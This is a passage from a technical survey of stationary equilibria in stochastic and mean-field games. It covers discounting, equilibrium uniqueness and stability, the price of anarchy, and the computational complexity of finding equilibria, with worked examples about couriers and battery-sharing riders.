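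Wang and Zhou assume a fixed end date, so strategies and populations can vary with time and the equilibrium is generally not stationary. They cite work on time-inconsistent agents in discrete time with no end date, which is closer to the couriers' situation.

### Weights that depend on the date or the state

A player may also attach weights to particular dates, for example if she knows how a platform's risk of closing will change. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, lets each player value payoffs at stages 1, 2, 3, … with any weights that never increase and sum to 1. Such weights include exponential discounting, an average over the first n stages, and power-law discounting with α above 1. If α is 1 or less, the weights t^(−α) have an infinite sum, so they cannot be rescaled to sum to 1.

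Every game of this kind with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium in Markov strategies, which depend only on the date and the current state. The proof starts with a version of the game that ends after T stages. In the last stage, the players face a one-shot game in each state, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Working backwards gives an equilibrium for every date and state. As T grows, the action probabilities converge along a subsequence for every date and state. The total weight of the stages after T goes to zero, so the limit is an equilibrium of the infinite game.

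Neyman is mainly concerned that players rarely know their weights exactly. A strategy that is optimal for one set of weights can do badly for another that looks almost the same. In the Big Match, suppose Ann thinks the discount factor is 0.999 when it is really 0.9999. The weight of any single day then differs by at most 0.0009. Her optimal stationary strategy at 0.999 hides one pebble with probability about 0.001. At 0.9999, that strategy guarantees her only 0.09, although the value of the game is still ½.

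Neyman proves that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that is nearly optimal for all sufficiently similar weights. In games such as the Big Match, this strategy may have to depend on the history of play, so even a Markov strategy may not be enough.

Discount factors that depend on the state are easier to handle. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (Feng and Guo, 2026) studies games in which two opposed players choose actions and can also end the game. Its example of state-dependent discounting is a firm whose financing costs vary with its cash reserves. If all the discount factors stay below some number smaller than one, and rewards do not grow too fast, Shapley's contraction argument still gives a stationary equilibrium. The discount factor is the same whenever the same state recurs, so a player can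 still ignore the date.

### Exponential agents with different rates

If every agent discounts exponentially, their rates need not be equal. Fink's proof already allowed this for finitely many players. For couriers, divide the population into finitely many types, where type k has mass m_k and discount rate β_k. All types face the same completion times, but type k values always choosing action i at

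V_i^k(μ) = r_i/(e^(β_k·τ_i(μ)) − 1).

We assign to each distribution μ all distributions that place each type only on its own best actions. This correspondence has nonempty convex values and a closed graph, as in the one-type case, so it has a fixed point by Kakutani's theorem. Little's law holds for each type separately and gives each type's stationary strategy.

Suppose the two jobs have b_1 = b_2 = 1 and the population has mass 2. Three quarters of the agents are impatient and discount at rate 1, while the rest are patient and discount at rate 0.5. In equilibrium, all the impatient agents do job 1, where a queue raises the completion time to 1.5. Job 1 is worth 0.287 to them, compared with 0.280 for job 2. All the patient agents do job 2, which is worth 2.35 to them, compared with 0.90 for job 1.

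The outcome can differ if these agents must agree on one plan. Suppose they jointly own a small firm that faces no queues, and they judge each plan by the average of their valuations. The firm then weights a reward after time t by ¾e^(−t) + ¼e^(−t/2), which is not exponential. Always doing job 1 is worth 0.822 and always doing job 2 is worth 0.797, but doing job 1 twice and then job 2 forever is worth 0.865. The impatient owners give almost no weight to distant rewards, so the patient owners' preferences largely determine the later part of the plan.

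## How many equilibria there are, whether play reaches them, and what they cost

The existence proofs guarantee at least one stationary equilibrium, but they do not show whether there are others, whether a population that starts elsewhere would reach one, or how much reward agents lose if it does. When agents choose among congested actions, the answers depend on how they discount and on whether crowding at one action also delays agents who choose another.

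### When each crowd delays only itself

For most of their results, Li and colleagues assume rate monotonicity, which means that an action never has a shorter completion time when agents carry it out at a higher rate. This assumption implies that the number of agents on one action has no effect of its own on another action's completion time. Suppose action i had at least as many agents under distribution μ′ as under μ, but a shorter completion time. Its rate, which is μ_i/τ_i by Little's law, would then be higher under μ′, so rate monotonicity would require its completion time to be at least as long under μ′, a contradiction. More agents therefore never make an action faster, and if action i has the same number of agents under both distributions, the argument applies in both directions and its completion time must be the same.

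If action i has the same mass under both distributions, the argument works in both directions, so the two completion times are equal. (If nobody uses the action, both rates are zero, so we use continuity instead. The times are equal at every small positive mass, so they are equal in the limit.) Each τ_i therefore depends only on μ_i. Similar reasoning shows that the rate of an action never falls as its mass grows, so the assumption also excludes gridlock, where extra couriers clog the streets until fewer meals arrive.

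Suppose all rewards are positive. The value of always choosing action i is then a function V_i(μ_i) that never rises as μ_i grows. An earlier section proved existence without Kakutani's theorem by maximising

Φ(μ) = Σ_i ∫₀^(μ_i) V_i(z) dz.

Because no V_i ever rises, Φ is concave, and this gives us the converse: every equilibrium maximises Φ. A concave function lies on or below its tangents, so for any other distribution ν,

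Φ(ν) − Φ(μ) ≤ Σ_i V_i(μ_i)·(ν_i − μ_i).

If μ is an equilibrium, every action in use has the highest value v, so Σ_i V_i(μ_i)·μ_i = vm. No action has a value above v, so Σ_i V_i(μ_i)·ν_i is at most vm. The right-hand side is therefore at most zero, and no ν does better than μ.

The maximisers of a concave function form a convex set, so any average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Φ is constant on the line segment between them, so the V_i, and hence the completion times, must be constant there too. Equilibria can therefore differ only in how agents split between equally good actions whose completion times don't change with the split. Suppose 300 couriers choose between two identical districts that can each employ 200 without a queue. Any split that puts at most 200 in each district is an equilibrium. With 500 couriers, queues form and only the even split is an equilibrium.

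Although agents get the same value in all these equilibria, the total reward can vary greatly. For example, the two jobs from before pay 1 after 1 unit of time and 15 after 4. When a population of mass 1 discounts at β = ln 2, there are no queues and every plan is worth 1, so every split between the two jobs is an equilibrium. But the population earns 1 per unit of time if everyone does job 1, and 3.75 if everyone does job 2.

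### Whether agents find the equilibrium

Whether a population reaches equilibrium depends on how agents revise their choices. Under the best response dynamic, a small share of agents reconsider in each short interval and switch to the action that is currently best. Under the Smith dynamic, agents compare their action with other actions and switch to a better one at a rate proportional to the gain. Both rules move agents, on balance, towards actions with higher values, so Φ rises at the rate Σ_i V_i·dμ_i/dt, which is positive until the population reaches an equilibrium. The population cannot get stuck anywhere else, because Φ has no local maximum below its highest value.

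Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by showing that their game is stable in the sense of Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*. A game with payoffs F_i is stable if

Σ_i (F_i(μ) − F_i(ν))·(μ_i − ν_i) ≤ 0

for all distributions μ and ν. Roughly, when agents switch, the actions they join become worse relative to the actions they leave. This holds for the couriers because V_i never rises with μ_i, so no term in the sum is positive. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the best response and Smith dynamics, among others, converge to the set of equilibria in every stable game.

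They also show that moving towards better payoffs does not guarantee convergence in every stable game. In one example, a population plays rock-paper-scissors, and agents almost ignore a strategy while the strategy it beats is doing well. Agents still move towards better payoffs on balance, but from many starting points the population circles forever, even though the game has only one equilibrium. The couriers' concave function Φ rules out such cycles, which stability alone does not, because a population that kept returning to the same distribution could not keep raising Φ.

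Both results assume that completion times adjust as soon as the population changes and that agents can switch at any moment. Real couriers finish their current order before switching, and queues take time to clear, so couriers may respond to waits that are already out of date.

### Three equilibria at a battery station

If actions share a resource, agents crowding into one action can delay those who choose another, and these conclusions can fail. This happens with the 200 electric-bike riders from before, who share 100 charged batteries an hour. In an equivalent example from Li and colleagues, a short trip takes half an hour and one battery and has a reward of e ≈ 2.72, a long trip takes three hours and two batteries and has a reward of e⁵ ≈ 148, and β = 1 per hour.

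| Riders on long trips | Wait per battery | Value of long trips | Value of short trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 minutes | 0.369 | 0.425 |
| 40 | 82 minutes | 0.488 | 0.501 |
| 48.6 | 80 minutes | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 60 | 77 minutes | 0.568 | 0.548 |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 2.77 | 1.58 |

There are three equilibria: everyone makes short trips, everyone makes long trips, or about 49 riders make long trips and the rest make short ones. The third is unstable. If a few more riders switch to long trips, long trips become the better choice, and others follow until everyone makes them. If a few switch to short trips instead, everyone ends up making short trips. The other two equilibria are stable, so which one the population reaches depends on where it starts.

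Each switch to long trips shortens the wait for batteries. This benefits riders on long trips more, because they wait for two batteries per trip, so each switch gives other riders more reason to switch too. At the mixed equilibrium, cutting the wait by one minute per battery raises the value of long trips by about 3.3% and that of short trips by 2.0%.

Without discounting, the same change would raise earnings per hour by 0.6% for long trips and 0.9% for short ones. A shorter wait then helps an action in proportion to how many batteries it uses per hour. When agents move to the action that uses batteries faster, they lengthen the wait, which hurts that action most and so discourages others from following. Li and colleagues can therefore prove that, with two actions and one shared resource, every equilibrium is stable when agents don't discount. In the example, the only equilibrium without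 discounting is for everyone to make long trips. Li and colleagues also give conditions under which discounting makes a mixed equilibrium unstable. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the battery example does not meet them.

The number of equilibria rises and then falls as the discount rate β increases. Below about 0.96 per hour, the only equilibrium is for everyone to make long trips. Between about 0.96 and 1.22, all three equilibria exist, and above that range the only one is for everyone to make short trips. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) proves uniqueness for another class of games, with finitely many players, when the discount rate is high relative to how much payoffs vary and how often rivals move. The equilibrium conditions then form a contraction, so Banach's theorem applies.

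### Uniqueness when agents have states

In games with states, the equilibrium can be unique if growth by some agents discourages growth by others. Light and Weintraub (2019), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, prove this for a broad class of games that includes firms investing in capacity. For such firms, their conditions are roughly as follows:

- A firm that is larger today is likely to be larger tomorrow.
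- A firm is less likely to grow when its competitors are larger.
- Each firm has only one best strategy.
- If the rest of the industry stayed fixed, a firm's long-run prospects would not depend on its initial size.
- A single number that rises with firm size, such as total capacity, captures everything about the industry that matters to a firm.

There cannot be two different equilibria. Suppose there were two, H and L, with at least as much total capacity in H as in L. Take two firms of the same size, one in each equilibrium. The firm in H is no more likely to grow, and since smaller firms tend to stay smaller, it is no more likely than the firm in L to exceed any given size at any later date. In the long run, the probability that a firm is a given size equals the share of firms of that size in its equilibrium. H therefore has no more capacity than L, so the two capacities are equal. Firms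 then face the same incentives in both equilibria, so they choose the same strategy and produce the same size distribution.

*Stationary Ergodic Mean-Field Games of Constrained Singular Controls* (Ferrari, Lempa and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to firms that maximize long-run average profit and can adjust their productivity only at random times. The population affects each firm through one number, such as a market price. The map from an assumed value of this number to the value that firms' best responses produce is continuous and decreasing, so it has only one fixed point.

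If agents instead encourage each other to grow, there may be several equilibria. In the labour market that Buhai studies, firms might offer high wages only because they expect others to. This feedback could sustain several different wage distributions, but one of the model's assumptions rules it out.

The courier game also has only one equilibrium, in which half the bikes are good, but Light and Weintraub's theorem does not cover it. In equilibrium, couriers with worn bikes are indifferent between repairing and not repairing, so their best strategy is not unique. A worn bike that is repaired is also certain to be good next week, while a bike that is already good has only an 80% chance of being good.

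The couriers may also never reach this equilibrium. Suppose that every week they all assume the current premium for a good bike will last. If fewer than half the bikes are good, everyone with a worn bike repairs it, and otherwise nobody does. The share of good bikes then settles into a four-week cycle of about 46%, 91%, 73% and 58%. If each courier instead reconsidered at random moments, the share would move to one half and stay there, because each small change would affect the premium before most couriers had responded.

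*A Myopic Adjustment Process for Mean Field Games* (2020) studies a learning rule of this kind for games with finitely many states and actions. Under fairly broad conditions, a population that starts close enough to an equilibrium with a deterministic strategy converges to it. The result does not apply to the couriers' equilibrium, which requires randomisation, and does not guarantee convergence from distant starting points. Elokda and colleagues adapt the processes for one-shot games to agents with states, so that strategies and states change together. But a process that converges when only strategies change may not converge when states change too.

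### Measuring the loss

Even if agents reach an equilibrium, they may earn less than they could. Li and colleagues measure the total undiscounted reward per unit of time, Σ_i r_i·x_i. The price of anarchy is the largest ratio of the best attainable total to the equilibrium total, over all games in a class and all their equilibria. If the price of anarchy is 2, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total.

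In the congested version of the two jobs, with a mass of 3 and β = 1, agents in equilibrium do job 1 at rate 1 and job 2 at rate 0.370, for a total of 1 + 15 × 0.370 = 6.55. If everyone did job 2, the total would be 15 × ¾ = 11.25, or 1.72 times as much.

The difference of 4.70 has two causes. A mass of 0.52 of the agents queues for job 1, and moving them to job 2 would add 1.95 without reducing the rate of job 1. Moving the other agents from job 1 to job 2 would add 2.75, because job 2 yields more per unit of time.

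Whether the second part is a loss depends on why agents discount. If they discount because the platform might close, a planner should account for that risk too. By the agents' own values, the best constant arrangement puts a mass of 1 in job 1 and 2 in job 2, so the only waste in equilibrium is the queue. The best arrangement's total value is 1.36 times the equilibrium total. A fee of just under 0.519 for each job 1 would produce this arrangement. Agents would be about as well off as before, since they would pay the fee instead of waiting, and whoever collected the fee would gain.

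### A bound that depends on the longest job

Li and colleagues prove that, under rate monotonicity, the best total is at most M + 1 times the total in equilibrium, where M is the largest value of (e^(βτ) − 1)/(βτ) over all actions and population distributions.

The proof splits the actions in the best arrangement into two groups. One group contains the actions that agents carry out at least as fast in equilibrium as in the best arrangement. These actions bring no more reward there than in equilibrium, so they contribute at most the equilibrium total to its reward.

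The other group contains the actions that agents carry out faster in the best arrangement. By rate monotonicity, they take at least as long there as in equilibrium, so always choosing one of them is worth no more than it is in equilibrium, and hence no more than the equilibrium value v. Since V_i = r_i/(e^(βτ_i) − 1), the reward per agent per unit of time is

r_i/τ_i = V_i·(e^(βτ_i) − 1)/τ_i ≤ v·βM.

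There are at most m agents, so this group contributes at most mvβM. In equilibrium, every agent earns v·(e^(βτ) − 1)/τ per unit of time, which is at least vβ because e^y − 1 ≥ y. The equilibrium total is at least mvβ, so this group contributes at most M times that total. Adding the bounds for the two groups gives a factor of M + 1.

In the congested two-job example, the longest completion time is 4, so M = (e⁴ − 1)/4 ≈ 13.4 and the bound is 14.4, far above the actual ratio of 1.72. The bound for the food-delivery couriers is about 2.35, but they lose nothing, because in equilibrium they carry every order from both districts.

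No bound smaller than M + 1 holds for all games with the same M. Suppose job 1 takes almost no time but agents can start it only at a limited rate, while job 2 is long and has no such limit. In equilibrium, everyone may queue for job 1 until the wait makes it no better than job 2. Almost all of them could do job 2 instead without reducing the rate at which job 1 gets done. Li and colleagues show that the ratio in such games can come as close to M + 1 as we like.

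The bound grows quickly with the length of the longest job. It is 2.7 if βτ is at most 1, about 30 if it is at most 5, and over 2,200 if it is at most 10. With no limit on the length of jobs, the price of anarchy is infinite for every β above zero, because a long job can yield far more per unit of time than a short one and still be worth less to an impatient agent. Li and colleagues therefore suggest shortening the action with the longest completion time. This lowers the worst-case bound but may not raise the total in a particular game.

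The bound does not apply to the battery station, because rate monotonicity fails there. Together, the riders earn 272 an hour if everyone makes short trips and about 7,420, the most the battery supply allows, if everyone makes long trips. At β = 1 both are equilibria, so a poor starting point can cost the riders 96% of their potential earnings. Above β = 1.22, the only equilibrium is for everyone to make short trips.

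### Why the bound is 2 without discounting

As β approaches zero, M approaches 1 and the bound approaches 2. The same proof works directly for agents who don't discount, with r_i/τ_i in place of V_i. Each group of actions then contributes at most the equilibrium total.

The earlier two-route example shows how the loss can approach this limit. In equilibrium everyone uses route 1, half of them waiting, and they earn 2 in total. If the waiting half used route 2 instead, which yields 1 and has no capacity limit, the total would be 3. Now suppose route 1 takes almost no time instead of 1 unit, but still admits only a mass of 1 per unit of time. Everyone still queues for it, but almost the whole mass of 2 could use route 2 without reducing traffic on route 1. The best total is now close to 4.

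Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove that the price of anarchy is also 2 for agents with states and shared resources, if all agents have the same type and congestion is symmetric. So without discounting, sharing a resource does not worsen the worst case in these games. They contrast this with ordinary routing games, where the price of anarchy can be unbounded.

If completion times are rate monotone, the price of anarchy under power-law discounting is again 2 whenever a stationary equilibrium exists. As we saw, agents in such an equilibrium use only actions with the highest reward per unit of time, so the proof for agents who don't discount applies unchanged. For α above 1, some games have no stationary equilibrium, and the result doesn't cover them.

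The result also depends on agents committing to a plan at time 0. Suppose instead that sophisticated agents make a new choice after each job. Let α = 2, with no queues. A short job takes 1 unit of time and gives a reward of 1, while a long job takes N units and gives a reward of N². Both jobs are worth 1 to the current self, but the short job brings all later rewards sooner, so always doing the short job is an equilibrium. Each agent then earns 1 per unit of time instead of N. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the loss is unbounded, as it is under exponential discounting.

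## Computing a stationary equilibrium

An analyst who knows a game's rewards and delays can test any possible equilibrium, but Kakutani's theorem doesn't help her choose which ones to test, because its proof relies on compactness. Testing every distribution soon becomes impractical as the number of districts grows. With shares in whole percentages, there are 101 possible distributions for two districts and about 4 trillion for ten.

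Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits needed to describe the problem. Many equilibria involve irrational numbers, so finding one often means approximating it to a chosen accuracy.

### When there is only one number to find

Bisection finds an equilibrium when there are two actions. Unless everyone choosing the same action is an equilibrium, each action is better when nobody chooses it, so comparing the two actions at the midpoint of the range shows which half contains an equilibrium. For example, suppose the 500 couriers have a discount rate of ln 2 per hour. The North is worth more than the South when 250 couriers choose the North, less at 375, less at 312.5 and more at 281.25. The equilibrium therefore has between 281.25 and 312.5 couriers in the North,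 and five more tests locate it to within one courier. Bisection requires only that the delays be continuous, but it finds just one equilibrium even if there are several.

When there are many actions, each with its own queue, we can search for the common value v instead, because the filling rule gives the mass that each action attracts at any v. For the two jobs at β = 1 and a population of mass 8, the jobs attract a total mass of 7.4 at v = 0.1 and 8.8 at v = 0.05, so the equilibrium v lies between 0.05 and 0.1. With a hundred jobs, each test would take longer, but the search wouldn't need more tests. For other delays that depend only on an action's own mass and never fall as it grows, the equilibria maximise the concave function Φ, and standard convex optimisation methods can find the maximum.

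### Two opposed players

In a two-player zero-sum game, value iteration applies Shapley's operator repeatedly, and each update multiplies the error by at most the discount factor δ. Reducing the error to a millionth of its initial value takes at most 20 updates at δ = 0.5, about 1,400 at 0.99, and about 138,000 at 0.9999. Each extra 9 in δ adds one digit to the description of the game but multiplies this bound by about ten, so the bound is polynomial in the length of the description only if δ stays below some fixed number less than one.

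For a long time nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every δ, even for turn-based games, in which only one player has a choice in each state. Halman's *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games, Parity Games, Mean Payoff Games* gives an algorithm for these games whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

This changed in October 2026, when OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of hundreds of results found by an internal AI model. They include algorithms for turn-based games with long-run average rewards. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes the one for games with chance moves. It determines which states have a value of at least zero in quasipolynomial time, meaning at most about L^(C·log L) steps, where L is the length of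 the input and C is a constant. With C = 1, an input of length 1,000 needs about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an algorithm that takes 2^L. OpenAI also released a quasipolynomial algorithm for mean-payoff parity games, which combine average rewards with a rule, used in checking software, about which states recur forever. Such algorithms already existed for parity games without rewards.

The result for average rewards also applies to turn-based discounted games. Suppose that after each stage play stops with probability 1 − δ, and the last reward then repeats forever. The expected long-run average equals (1 − δ) times the discounted sum, so the same strategies are optimal in both games. To find the value of a state, we can subtract a constant from every reward, check whether the state's value is at least zero, and use bisection to choose the next constant.

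Four days after OpenAI released its proofs, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that three had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. The conclusion about discounted games does not depend on OpenAI's proofs alone, because *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reached it by another method. Its algorithm works for any map that shrinks the largest difference between two lists of numbers, as Shapley's operator does. The algorithm starts with a cube that contains the fixed point and makes every side an eighth shorter in each round. This is much like bisection when there is one state, but with many states it is harder to tell which face of the cube can safely move inwards, since an update may raise one state's value only because the guesses for other states are too high. To find out which face can move, the algorithm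 solves smaller problems, each with at most half of the states.

This method also works for games in which both players choose simultaneously, but it gives only approximate solutions. The value of the earlier hide-and-seek game, for example, is (√17 − 3)/2, which is irrational.

In November, Lu and colleagues proved a lemma that goes further, covering any map from a cube to itself that never increases the largest difference between corresponding entries of two lists. For any q, an algorithm can find a list that the map changes by at most 2^(−q), in time polynomial in q and the number of entries. If Shapley's operator changes a list by at most ε, that list is within ε/(1 − δ) of the true values, so raising δ from 0.99 to 0.999 requires only one more digit of accuracy. The lemma therefore implies a polynomial-time method for approximating the values of all finite discounted games between two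 opposed players. For turn-based games, a close enough approximation also identifies the exact values.

Lu and colleagues instead use the lemma to make the number of arithmetic operations independent of the size of the rewards and of how close δ is to one. They achieve this for turn-based games with any fixed number of chance states, including none.

The table compares how many times each method may have to evaluate Shapley's operator to get D correct digits in a game with d states, when δ has k nines (0.99 has two). The constant C differs between rows.

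| Method | Bound on evaluations |
|---|---|
| Value iteration | about 2.3·D·10^k |
| Soleymani and Farina | (k + D)^(C·(log d)²) |
| Lu and colleagues | C·d⁶⁰·(k + D + log d) |

With d⁶⁰ in its bound, the polynomial method is of theoretical interest only. At ordinary discount factors, value iteration is far more practical.

### Following a path

All of these methods for opposed players rely on an operator that never increases the distance between two lists of values. Most equilibrium problems have no such operator, but there is still a systematic way to search for a fixed point. Suppose f is a continuous map from the set of distributions over three districts to itself, such as one of the approximations in Kakutani's proof. Divide the triangle of distributions into small triangles. Label each corner with a district that has some couriers and whose share does not rise under f. Such a district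 always exists because the shares add up to 1 before and after. If the corners of a small triangle have all three labels, no share can rise much there, so none can fall much either, and every point in the triangle is nearly a fixed point.

To find such a triangle, we call a side a door if its ends have labels 1 and 2. A triangle with all three labels has one door, and every other triangle has two or none. On the outer edge where district 3 is empty, all labels are 1 or 2 and the two ends of the edge have different labels, so the number of doors is odd. The other outer edges have no doors. We enter through an outer door and leave each triangle by its other door, if it has one. The walk never returns to a triangle it has already passed through, so it either leaves by another outer door or stops in a triangle with all three labels. Each walk that leaves uses two outer doors, and the number of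 outer doors is odd, so at least one walk must stop inside.

The same idea works with more districts, but the walk may pass through a large fraction of the small pieces, whose number grows exponentially with the number of districts.

The class PPAD consists of the search problems that we can reduce to following such a path. We know one end of a path, can quickly compute the next and previous step from any point, and have to find another end. Another end always exists, but the path may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

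PPAD-hardness is strong evidence that no efficient general algorithm exists, but it is not a proof. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since anyone can quickly check a proposed end of a path. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that none of the results OpenAI released that October bring the P versus NP question closer to an answer. PPAD-hardness also concerns the worst case, so many particular games may be easy to solve.

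Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete. Repeating that game forever with discounting gives a stochastic game with one state, whose stationary equilibria are the equilibria of the one-shot game. Finding one of the stationary equilibria that Fink and Takahashi proved to exist is therefore at least as hard. Hansen and Nie cite proofs by Deng and co-authors and by Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is in PPAD for any finite discounted game, including those with many states.

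The couriers' game can be just as hard if delays depend on the whole population. Take a symmetric two-player game in which action i earns A_ij against action j, with all payoffs positive. Consider a population of mass 1 with β = 1 and a reward of 1 for every action, and let

τ_i(μ) = ln(1 + 1/Σ_j A_ij·μ_j).

Always choosing action i is then worth 1/(e^(τ_i) − 1) = Σ_j A_ij·μ_j, which is what action i earns in the one-shot game against an opponent who plays each action j with probability μ_j. An equilibrium distribution of the couriers' game is therefore a symmetric equilibrium of the one-shot game, and finding one is PPAD-hard. The completion times τ_i are positive and continuous, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists but not that it is easy to find.

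In practice, researchers often use iterative methods without such guarantees. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2026) presents several, including fictitious play, in which agents respond to the average of all past distributions. With the two identical districts, agents who respond only to the latest distribution all switch back and forth forever. If 30% start in the North and agents respond to the average instead, the average share in the North goes to 65%, 43%, 58%, 46% and 55%, and approaches one half. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly, no method of this kind can find an equilibrium quickly in every game.

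### Players who take turns

One-shot games are hard to solve because players choose at the same time. In a turn-based game with one state, the only player with a choice picks her best action. But turn-based games with many states are also hard unless the players' interests are opposed. In 2022, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard at δ = ½ when the number of players can grow with the game. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved it the same year for just two players. Both results hold for some small, unspecified constant error.

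Hansen and Nie simplified the hardness proof in 2025 and gave an explicit error threshold. If payoffs are multiplied by 1 − δ and lie between 0 and 1, finding strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating is PPAD-hard for every ε below about 0.0006. This holds for games in which two players strictly alternate moves and have at most two actions in each state.

The proof builds a logic circuit out of a game. Each wire is a state with actions 0 and 1, and the probability of action 1 represents the signal. For a NOT gate, suppose Bob controls state u and Ann controls state v. If Ann chooses 0 in v, play moves to u, where she earns more the more likely Bob is to choose 1. If she chooses 1, she gets a fixed moderate reward, and neither player earns anything afterwards. Ann therefore chooses 0 when Bob probably chooses 1, and 1 when he probably chooses 0. Later rewards could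 affect this comparison, but at δ = ½ they add at most 1/12 to her payoff. Other arrangements of states act as OR gates, or turn an unclear signal into two signals, at least one of which is clear. The circuit may contain loops, and a stationary equilibrium gives a consistent set of signals for the whole circuit. Finding such a set is known to be PPAD-complete.

The difficulty comes from requiring that strategies not depend on the stage. If they can, we can assume that play ends after stage 11 and work backwards, choosing the best action in each state at each stage. Rewards after stage 11 have a total weight of 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, so no player can gain more than this by deviating, whatever happens later. The computation takes only 11 passes through the states. A stationary equilibrium of equal accuracy is simpler to describe, but finding one is PPAD-hard in the worst case.

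Hansen and Nie also proved that the exact two-player problem is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. Once we know the equilibrium values, linear programming recovers the strategies. In a state that Ann controls, she can mix her best actions to give Bob any value between the lowest and highest that those actions would give him. We can therefore search for the values without multiplying unknown values by unknown probabilities. With three players, Ann's mixture must give both other players the right values at once, so this simplification no longer works.

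If a two-player turn-based game is defined by rational numbers, it has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities. Hansen and Nie give three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

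### When some players may choose badly

According to the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, finding an approximate equilibrium in a game with many players is hard even if a few of them are allowed to choose badly: for some fixed error and some fixed share of players, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies in which everyone outside that share is within the error of a best response. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) describes this version for games in which each player plays separate two-player games with her neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Repeating such a game forever gives a discounted game with one state, so the conjecture also covers stationary equilibria.

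In the October collection, OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in its original form, although *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still assumes it. The original form also requires a quasilinear reduction, meaning that the translated problem is only slightly longer than the one it came from. A reduction that greatly lengthened the problem would transfer a weaker lower bound on running time.

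Lower bounds on running time need a stronger assumption than PPAD-hardness. Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, for some fixed error, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player takes about n^(log n) steps, which almost matches the best known algorithm. The proof assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which holds that solving PPAD's path-following problem takes nearly exponential time.

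The original hypothesis states that solving 3SAT takes exponential time in n, where 3SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that this hypothesis is false. Lower bounds that assume it are therefore no longer supported, although they could still be true.

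A subexponential algorithm for 3SAT would not necessarily undermine Rubinstein's bound. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) combines the PPAD version with the PCP conjecture. The combined conjecture states that, in games with m players on each side, where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours, finding an approximate equilibrium for most players takes 2^m steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rounding every probability to a few digits turns this search into a 3SAT problem whose number of variables is proportional to m. A 3SAT algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would therefore refute the combined conjecture, while one that took 2^(n/log n) steps would not. The PPAD-hardness results for stationary equilibria assume neither hypothesis, so they hold in either case.
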